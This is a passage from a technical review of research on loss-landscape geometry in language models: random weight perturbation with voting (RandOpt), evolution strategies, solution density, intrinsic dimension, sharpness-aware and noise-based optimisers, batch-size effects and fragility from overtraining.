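2. Add each one to the pretrained weights and score the resulting model on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the 50 models with the highest scores.
4. For each new question, let all 50 models answer and return the most common answer.

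RandOpt can test all its guesses at once. With 2,000 guesses on 200 chips, it took 3.2 minutes to bring OLMo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, to 70 per cent on Countdown.

Evolution strategies also start by scoring random perturbations, but they then average the perturbations, weighted by score, move the model in that direction and repeat. In their comparison, Gan and Isola ran them for 167 rounds of 30 perturbations each. The comparison also included two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which sample answers, score them and use gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO trains a second model to predict the scores, while GRPO compares several answers to the same question.

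These are Gan and Isola's accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt, 50 votes | Evolution strategies, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 39.9 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 42.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 58.8 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| OLMo3, 7B | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

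RandOpt beat every method that gave a single answer, but evolution strategies with voting beat RandOpt on all four models. Results on other tasks varied more. On Countdown, RandOpt raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 10 to 58 per cent, compared with 35 for PPO. It raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score only to 8 per cent, compared with 15 for PPO. On programming with the OLMo3 model before its chat training, RandOpt reached 41 per cent and evolution strategies reached 62.

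Gan and Isola intended all the methods to use the same amount of computation in training, but the amounts match only roughly. By their formula and listed settings, PPO used about half as much as RandOpt. GRPO used four fifths as much as RandOpt if its batch of 1,024 counts answers, or more than six times as much if it counts questions.

RandOpt also needs 50 generated answers for every question after training. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* that keeping only the best guess lowers the 1.5-billion model's score from 76.4 to 67.9 on GSM8K and from 59.7 to 48.5 on a set of competition problems. Gan and Isola recovered most of the gain in one model by training it on the ensemble's answers, which gave 74.9 on GSM8K, though this step uses gradient descent.

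Some of the gain comes only from formatting. The GSM8K checker looks for the answer after a particular marker, so a model can solve a problem and still get no credit if it leaves the marker out. In Gan and Isola's analysis of the 3-billion-parameter model, RandOpt gained credit on 19.0 per cent of the questions by fixing the format and on 12.3 per cent by correcting a wrong answer. The original model had therefore already found about three fifths of the newly credited answers. GRPO's gains also came partly from formatting.

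### The same gains with frozen weights

RandOpt raised the smallest Qwen model's GSM8K score by 14 points, although none of the 500 perturbations in the density test matched or beat the original score. If single perturbations do not help, the voting must account for much of the gain. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) explored this possibility in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* by reproducing RandOpt's gains and then changing less and less of the model.

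Perturbing any single layer block of OLMo3-7B recovered much of the gain on Countdown, and perturbing one component of its first block recovered at least 85 per cent of it. Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged and added a small random bonus or penalty to the model's output score for each token in the vocabulary, fixed for all questions. The rest of the procedure followed RandOpt, with 5,000 guesses, 50 survivors and a vote. They also tried plain voting, in which the original model answers 50 times with some randomness and all the answers count in the vote.

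| Model and task | Original | Random weights (RandOpt) | Random output bias | Plain voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 44.3 | 55.3 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Countdown | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| OLMo3 7B, Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

Across 28 combinations of model and task, random weights and random output biases were statistically indistinguishable on 22, and each was better on three. Plain voting usually did about as well on strong models, but on weaker ones selection sometimes helped because too many of the unfiltered answers were wrong. Gan and Isola had reported much weaker results for plain voting, with a score of only 41.0 on GSM8K for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The two teams may have used different amounts of randomness when sampling, and Dufour and colleagues found that weaker models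 are very sensitive to this setting.

This is a serious objection to the geometric explanation, because a bias on the output scores does not change the weights, so the width of the basin around them cannot affect the result. Dufour and colleagues also show why the two kinds of noise behave alike. At σ = 0.001, a linear approximation of how the weights affect the output scores correctly predicted 90 per cent of the tokens that weight noise changed, so the noise mostly acts as a shift in those scores.

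They also examined the perturbations selected for OLMo3 on Countdown. The directions of these perturbations were no more alike than those of random pairs. The best one scored 11 points above the original model on the selection examples but only 2.4 points above it on new ones. Luck could produce most of that gap. If 1,000 perturbed models were equally good but their scores on 200 questions had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would still be almost 10 points above the average.

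Dufour and colleagues did not measure how density changes with size, and their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters. They accept that the region around pretrained weights may have useful structure, but argue that the gains do not require it.

### Evidence for structure near the weights

A single merged model cannot benefit from voting, so it tests more cleanly whether useful weights lie nearby. In *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026) combined 500 scored perturbations into one update, giving more weight to those that agreed with the others. They accepted the update only if it helped on separate examples, then sampled around the new weights and repeated the process. Averaged over five models and five tasks, the final model scored 8.1 points higher than the original and recovered more than half of the ensemble's gain. On Countdown,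 an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from 10.8 to 42.3 per cent, while RandOpt's best single guess scored 10.7.

They also repeatedly split the best perturbations into two halves and compared the directions in which each half varied most. The overlap was greater than chance in all 25 combinations of model and task, though the average direction was reproducible in only 10. Chance here means the overlap of two random subspaces, so structure common to all the perturbations, whether or not they scored well, would also raise the overlap above chance. Gan and Isola's program had a flaw that created such structure, since it reused the same noise for weight tables of the same shape. The improvement of the merged models on new questions is therefore the stronger evidence.

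Cendra and colleagues searched more systematically, restricting the changes to 64 random directions and choosing each new guess with a statistical model of the scores so far. With 200 guesses, this method matched or beat the best of 1,000 RandOpt guesses in most settings. One run found a version of the 3-billion-parameter model that scored 34.5 per cent on Countdown, compared with 15.5 per cent for the original, but later runs never found that region again. Very good single models therefore exist near the pretrained weights, but they are rare even at this size.

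### A constant push

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, argue that adaptation mostly activates abilities the model already has. They studied 18 language models adapted with LoRA, a common method that freezes the weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. They split the change LoRA makes to the model's internal activations into a part that is constant across inputs and a part that varies. The constant part alone kept 85 per cent of the gain on 17 tasks. Training only one constant vector per layer gave an average accuracy of 74.6 per cent, compared with 74.5 for LoRA and 62.0 for the original models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this meant training about 40,000 parameters instead of 9.2 million.

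Adding a constant vector to the model's activations failed to teach it rules, such as counting vowels, that a simple readout of the original model's activations could not recover. But LoRA made some progress on counting vowels.

They explain solution density by the size of the region of pushes that work. To measure a region, they stretched, shrank and rotated a trained push and recorded the share of settings that kept at least half of its gain. They then ran a random search like Gan and Isola's, with 300 perturbations at each noise level, and counted any of the best 20 as an "expert" if it gained at least 10 points on new examples. Across the 72 pairs of model and behaviour from the eight models in which the search found any expert, region size and the share of experts had a rank correlation of 0.43. Across all 18 models the correlation was 0.27, and only 12 pairs contained an expert. The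 models also learned behaviours with larger regions more strongly, so region size and the share of experts may both partly reflect how easy a behaviour is.

In this search, the density of experts on GSM8K did not rise steadily with model size. It was 87 per cent in Qwen models with 3 and 9 billion parameters, 25 per cent in one with 7 billion and 12 per cent in one with 27 billion. In ten of the 18 models it was at most 3 per cent. Gröger and colleagues scaled the noise to each model according to how far it moved the activations, which partly solves the problem of comparing σ across sizes. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) makes a similar correction within a model, because equal noise can affect the parts of a network very differently. The result shows that Gan and Isola's trend depends on how we measure it, but does not refute the trend, since the largest models may have had little room to gain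 10 points.

Training can widen these regions in a model of fixed size. In OLMo-2-7B, the average region covered 13 per cent of the measured area after 449 billion training tokens, 40 per cent at the end of pretraining, and 78 per cent after the first stage of chat training.

### Fewer free directions

The idea that larger models are easier to adapt predates the idea of solution density. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured how many numbers a developer has to adjust to adapt a model. They trained a short list of d numbers and used a fixed random projection to turn each change in the list into a change to all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90 per cent of the score from fine-tuning every weight.

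On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples, the intrinsic dimension was 1,608 for BERT-Base and 1,037 for BERT-Large, two early language models. For the later RoBERTa models, it was 896 for the base size and 207 for the large one, which has about 355 million parameters. When any particular direction in the space of those parameters is projected onto the space spanned by 207 random directions, it keeps, on average, less than a thousandth of its length. Fine-tuning within the 207 directions could not succeed if it depended on one specific change to the weights, so a very large set of changes must work.

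Intrinsic dimension also fell with parameter count across more than a dozen public models, but these models differed in how they were trained. Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources for the cleaner experiment of training one design at many sizes. They did train RoBERTa-Base from scratch, and its intrinsic dimension fell steadily during pretraining. More training had the same kind of effect as more parameters, as it did for the regions in OLMo-2-7B.

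### Training from scratch and the number of examples

Dense solutions around a pretrained model are weak evidence about training from scratch. Gan and Isola found that RandOpt's performance on random weights stayed near zero at every model size. They saw a similar contrast in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Adding noise to random weights hardly changed its predictions, while adding noise to weights pretrained on many types of curve produced many plausible continuations. A network pretrained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, and noise could not improve it. The density of solutions therefore depends on what pretraining covered as well as on model size.

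Gradient descent also needs dense solutions much less than guessing does. In a model with a billion weights, noise with σ = 0.001 moves the weights a distance of about 32. If the loss were linear, the best of 1,000 such moves would lower it by about as much as a gradient step of length 0.003. Evolution strategies are similarly inefficient. The average of 30 random perturbations in 3 billion dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.0001 with the gradient, so nearly all of each step is in unrelated directions. The model keeps working only if random movement does little harm, as in a wide basin. A basin that widens with model size therefore helps random search directly, but gradient descent's step size is still limited by the sharpness, which has little effect on the loss under random noise.

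Density also has less effect on the number of examples than we might expect. Suppose we score N guesses on n examples, each answer being right or wrong. With 95 per cent probability, no guess scores higher on those examples than its true accuracy by more than

√(ln(N/0.05) / (2n)).

For 5,000 guesses and 200 examples, this is 17 percentage points. If good solutions were 200 times as rare, so that we needed a million guesses, it would rise only to 20 points, whereas using 1,000 examples with 5,000 guesses would cut it to 8. A high density of good solutions therefore mainly saves computation. In Cendra and colleagues' search with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using 1,000 selection examples instead of 200 raised the best run from 71.0 to 73.5 per cent and the worst from 68.2 to 70.6.

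Gan and Isola gave every model the same 200 examples, so their results cannot show whether larger models need fewer. Aghajanyan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect that they do. They derive a limit on the gap between training and test performance that depends on the intrinsic dimension and not on the number of parameters. In their experiments, a lower intrinsic dimension went with a smaller gap and better test scores. But those measurements came from checkpoints of a single RoBERTa-Base run, which differed only in the amount of pretraining, not in model size.

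## If a basin is widened without adding parameters, does training speed up?

In language models, widening the basin without adding parameters usually does not speed up training. Several methods widen it this way, and most of them slow training slightly. The clearest speed-ups come from changes in architecture, such as skip connections and normalisation, which alter much more than the width of the basin.

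Testing claim (b) requires experiments at a fixed model size, because comparing small and large models cannot isolate the effect of basin width. A larger model also has a lower capacity floor, larger early gradients and less interference between tasks, and any of these could explain why it trains faster.

### Training with noisy weights

Chen and colleagues built an optimiser, GO, that widens the basin directly. At every step, GO adds random noise with σ = 0.01 to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and applies that gradient to the original ones. On average this minimises the loss plus ½σ² tr(H), where H is the Hessian, so it penalises a large Hessian trace.

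They used GO to pretrain a 127-million-parameter model on web text and compared it with ordinary AdamW and two other methods. Continuous dropout multiplies each activation by a random factor. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes its gradient a short distance ρ uphill from the current weights. After 40,000 steps, they measured the loss with increasing noise on the weights:

| Method | No noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.035 |
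|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 7.41 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.47 | 6.62 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 3.12 | 3.32 | 5.01 |
| Dropout, strength 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.10 | 3.25 | 4.97 |
| Dropout, strength 0.4 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.72 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.52 |

All five alternatives to AdamW widened the basin, but they had a higher loss than AdamW without noise. GO widened it most. With the strongest noise, its loss rose by 0.41, compared with 4.36 for AdamW. GO minimises the loss with noise of σ = 0.01, but at that noise level its loss was the same as AdamW's.

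GO later caught up somewhat. After 300,000 steps its loss was 2.97 and AdamW's was 2.94, which halved the gap.

These results could hide a benefit of the wide basin, because the noise that widens it also makes the gradients less accurate. A fairer test widens the basin first and then trains both models in the same way. Chen and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned the AdamW and GO models with Adam on the Alpaca instructions. The two models learned the new task at nearly the same rate, but the GO model's wider basin protected what it already knew. Its loss on the original kind of text was 3.37, compared with 3.49 for the AdamW model.

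### Sharpness-aware minimisation

SAM targets the largest curvature rather than the average. It needs two gradients per step, one to find the uphill direction and one at the uphill point, so each step takes about twice as much computation.

Flattening the landscape with SAM does not automatically allow a higher learning rate. At x = 0.1, y = 0 in the two-parameter bowl, the gradient is 2. SAM steps uphill by 0.1 to x = 0.2, where the gradient is 4, and uses that gradient to update from x = 0.1. Plain gradient descent from x = 0.1 overshoots to a point further from the bottom when the learning rate exceeds 0.1, while SAM does so above 0.05. SAM's larger gradients can therefore cancel the increase in learning rate that a flatter landscape would allow.

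In *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) tested SAM on language models with 24 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They explain why SAM does worse than AdamW on text although it helps on images. The sharpness of the loss depends partly on how the model's outputs respond to its weights and partly on how the loss responds to those outputs. The second part shrinks when the model becomes more confident, even if its predictions are wrong. Nearly all of SAM's pressure to reduce sharpness acted through this second part in language models, whereas the two parts were roughly balanced in image models.

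Their remedy, Functional-SAM, uses the uphill weights only to compute how the outputs respond to the weights, and takes the prediction errors from the original weights. A further change, preconditioning, measures the uphill step in Adam's rescaled units. For a 24-million-parameter model, they measured the loss and the curvature at the end of training:

| Method | Loss | Sharpness | Hessian trace |
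|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.6 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.7 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.6 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.2 | 2,687 |

SAM cut the sharpness to a quarter but finished with a loss 0.02 higher than AdamW's. That difference is small, but repeated runs varied only in about the fourth decimal place. The model with the lowest loss had more than twice SAM's sharpness. Low sharpness alone therefore did not speed up training. The trace matches the ranking of the three SAM variants, but SAM's trace was also far below AdamW's, even though AdamW reached a lower loss.

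Preconditioned Functional-SAM made more progress than AdamW in the same number of steps at every model size, which is the best evidence in language models that a flatter landscape can go with faster descent. However, the gain was small for the extra computation. With 118 million parameters, its loss was 0.03 lower than AdamW's after 10,000 steps (about 1.3 billion tokens) and 0.02 lower in a run of about 2.4 billion tokens. AdamW's loss fell from 3.28 in the shorter run to 3.12 in the longer one, so using the extra computation for more steps would have helped far more. The method may also be slower than Singh and colleagues suggest. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, put Functional-SAM's running time at over six times AdamW's.

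Gangavarapu and colleagues also derive how SAM affects the early speed of learning in a simplified attention model, which learns the features of its data one at a time. Under gradient descent, the weight v for a feature of strength λ grows at a rate proportional to λ²v². Under SAM, the rate is proportional to

λ²v² − (2ρ/√3)λ²v.

The second term slows the learning of every feature. With ρ = 0.01, a weight of 0.05 grows 23 per cent more slowly than under gradient descent, and a weight of 0.02 grows 58 per cent more slowly. They argue that the slowdown is uneven and brings the learning times of simple and complex features closer together, which they connect with better performance on new data. This benefit concerns what the model learns rather than how soon the loss falls.

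Other studies also show that a training method can make a model more useful later without lowering its pretraining loss. In the 330-million-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained without dropout or weight decay, adding SAM raised the pretraining loss from 1.85 to 1.89 but also raised question-answering accuracy after fine-tuning from 83.0 to 84.4 per cent. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that SAM, larger peak learning rates and a shorter final decay of the learning rate all improved the trade-off between learning a new task and forgetting old ones, though they did not always lower the pretraining loss. A short phase of SAM in the middle of training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model reduced forgetting after fine-tuning and after compression to four bits per weight.

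### Small batches widen, large batches deepen

Batch size also changes the basin when model size is fixed. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 170-million-parameter model, small batches led to wider basins after 20,480 steps, while large batches led to deeper ones with a lower loss.

They explain this with a model of training as a noisy walk among several basins. The noise level, τ, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In the long run, the walk favours basins with a low value of

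F = L + (τ/2) ln det H,

where L is the loss at the bottom and det H is the product of all the curvatures there. A basin with a small product has a large volume. The probability of being in a basin is proportional to e^(−F/τ).

Suppose a model with two parameters has two basins, A with a loss of 2.00 and curvatures of 20 and 1, and B with a loss of 2.05 and curvatures of 2 and 1. At τ = 0.1, the model is in the wider basin B about 66 per cent of the time. A batch ten times as large reduces τ to 0.01, and the model is then in the deeper basin A about 98 per cent of the time. The theory assumes very small learning rates and a walk long enough to settle, and neither holds exactly in pretraining. It also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction at the bottom of each basin, but Cai and colleagues found downward curvature throughout training.

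The relation between width and speed depends on how we measure speed. The small-batch runs had wider basins than the large-batch runs and trained faster per token, but they trained more slowly per step, which is the opposite of what claim (b) leads us to expect. The number of updates alone could explain their speed per token, since a run with batches of 0.49 million tokens makes 16 updates from the text that a run with batches of 7.8 million uses for one. Gradient noise affects both speed and width, so the correlation between them is weak evidence about whether one causes the other.

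Zhou and colleagues used this trade-off to design a training schedule. Early in training, when even noisy gradients lower the loss quickly, they use batches of 0.49 million tokens. Each time progress slows, they multiply the batch size by four. A run that grew to 7.8 million tokens per batch reached nearly the same loss as one that used batches of that size throughout, with about a quarter of the tokens. Dividing the learning rate by 16 had nearly the same effect on the loss as multiplying the batch size by 16, or as dividing the learning rate by four and multiplying the batch size by four. All three change τ by the same factor.

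Zhou and colleagues also varied when the batch size increased. At a given step late in training, the loss was the same whether the increase had come early or late, so delaying it achieved the same loss with less training text. The runs that delayed it had spent longer with small batches, which favour wide basins. If a wide basin made later descent easier, we would expect these runs to have a lower loss than the others at the same step after the increase, but their loss curves only merged with the others. Zhou and colleagues say their theory cannot fully explain why the curves merge.

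### Skip connections and normalisation

The best evidence that the loss landscape affects training speed comes from changes to network architecture. Skip connections and normalisation (rescaling the numbers that pass between layers) made the very deep networks of 2015 to 2018 much easier to train. Li and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces of deep image classifiers and found that those without skip connections had chaotic surfaces. These networks also needed a starting learning rate ten times lower.

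A model with one weight and one constant, y = wx + b, shows why normalisation can help. Suppose the input x has a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, and the loss is half the average squared error. The Hessian has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and 10 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are about 102 and 0.0098. The condition number is about 10,400, and gradient descent at its best fixed learning rate needs about 24,000 steps to reduce both components of the error to 1 per cent of their starting values. If we subtract the mean from x before training, both eigenvalues become 1, and one step is enough. The two versions have the same number of parameters and can express the same functions.

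The normalised basin is wider by one measure. The trace falls from 102 to 2, so the model tolerates about seven times as much random noise for the same rise in loss. But the product of the two curvatures is 1 in both cases, so the low-loss region has the same area. Training speeds up because the basin is now round, whereas before it was far narrower in one direction than in the other.

Skip connections can speed up training without widening the basin, by starting gradient descent in a better place. Consider 20 layers that each multiply their input by a single weight of 0.5. The slope of the output with respect to any one weight is about 0.000002, so gradient descent barely moves. If each layer also adds its unchanged input to its output, it multiplies by 1 + w, and with every w near zero the slope is about 1. Here the skip connections shift the landscape without changing its shape. In real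 networks, whose layers are not linear, they can change the shape as well.

Skip connections and batch normalisation also affect other things that influence training speed. Sankararaman and colleagues found that the two together reduced gradient confusion. The architectural evidence shows that a better-shaped landscape can speed up training, but not how much of the gain in practical networks comes from width.

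### Does longer training make a model more fragile?

Chen and colleagues found that their model's basin widened during pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise raised perplexity (e to the power of the loss) more in models that had trained on more tokens. These models had lower perplexity before the noise was added, so the same rise in perplexity means a larger rise in loss for them. The effect therefore also holds when measured in loss.

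The added fragility can outweigh the benefit of more training. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B improved steadily as its pretraining went from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on conversations, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3 per cent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on an instruction-following test and about 2 per cent lower on a science test. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

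They explain the fragility with a network that multiplies two d × d weight matrices and learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s removes s² from the loss. It also gives the two matrices new non-zero weights, which amplify noise in each other. With noise of standard deviation γ on every weight, learning the feature changes the noisy loss by about

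(2dγ² − s)s.

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the noisy loss by 0.5, but one of strength 0.25 raises it by about 0.06. Late in training, only weak features are left to learn, so each new one lowers the clean loss but raises the noisy loss.

The two findings may describe different stages of training, with the basin widening for the first few hundred tokens per parameter and then narrowing. Chen and colleagues' main runs used about eight times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, or roughly 160 tokens per parameter. The 30-million-parameter model in Springer and colleagues' main experiments was trained on amounts of text ranging from about 130 to more than 4,000 tokens per parameter. The experiments also treated the learning rate differently, because Springer and colleagues trained a separate model for each amount of text and lowered its learning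 rate to zero at the end, whereas Chen and colleagues looked at successive points of a single run. The evidence for fragility late in training is stronger, because it covers several model sizes and fine-tuning as well as random noise, but it does not contradict early widening.

Larger models seem to become harder to fine-tune later in pretraining. OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, while Springer and colleagues saw no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter model with up to 3 trillion, or about 430 per parameter. If the effect depends on tokens per parameter, it would appear in the larger model only at about 17 trillion tokens. This fits the idea that larger models adapt more safely, but is not evidence about pretraining speed. In the smaller models, the pretraining loss kept falling while the tolerance for noise shrank.

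### Very high learning rates in very large networks

Large steps could also cause wide basins rather than result from them, as Fort and Jastrzebski's measurements suggested. In the 2024 essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern builds a much bolder conjecture on this idea. Gwern suggests that today's models settle into the nearest low-loss region, where they rely on memorised facts and statistical shortcuts. A network with far more parameters than its data requires would have smooth paths to distant regions. Very high learning rates would throw it out of narrow basins until it landed in a wide one that corresponds to a simpler, more general solution, and it could then learn from much less data.

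The two-weight example at the edge of stability is a small version of such a "catapult", because a learning rate too high for one solution drove the weights to a flatter one. Gwern proposes training dense networks of more than 10 trillion parameters for relatively few steps, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls. They would perform poorly until late in training and memorise little. Gwern cites small networks that suddenly generalise long after memorising their training data (grokking), and faster training with cyclical learning rates.

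Gwern calls the essay speculative and labels its confidence "unlikely". Results from ordinary language models give it little support. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, training with a peak learning rate about ten times the critical one ended at a worse loss. But their models were thousands of times smaller than Gwern's proposal requires, and the conjecture predicts poor losses for most of training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports gains from higher peak learning rates, which mildly support the part of the conjecture about flatter solutions, but not the part about learning from less data.

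### What this means for claim (b)

None of these experiments directly tests the first half of claim (b), that a wider basin permits larger stable steps. Chen and colleagues used the same settings for GO as for AdamW, and Singh and colleagues report tuning the learning rate only for AdamW. A direct test would raise the learning rate of two models of the same size and loss, one with a wider basin, until training diverged. The claim would be supported if the model with the wider basin stayed stable at a clearly higher learning rate and then reached a given loss in fewer steps.

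The second half, that a wider basin means more progress per step, has some support from preconditioned Functional-SAM and from architecture. With normalisation, the gain came from a better condition number, and the low-loss area did not change. GO, ordinary SAM and the batch-size runs are evidence against the second half, because the model with the wider basin made less progress per step in each case. The fine-tuning test with GO is the most direct evidence on adaptation, and the wider basin in that test reduced forgetting without speeding up learning.
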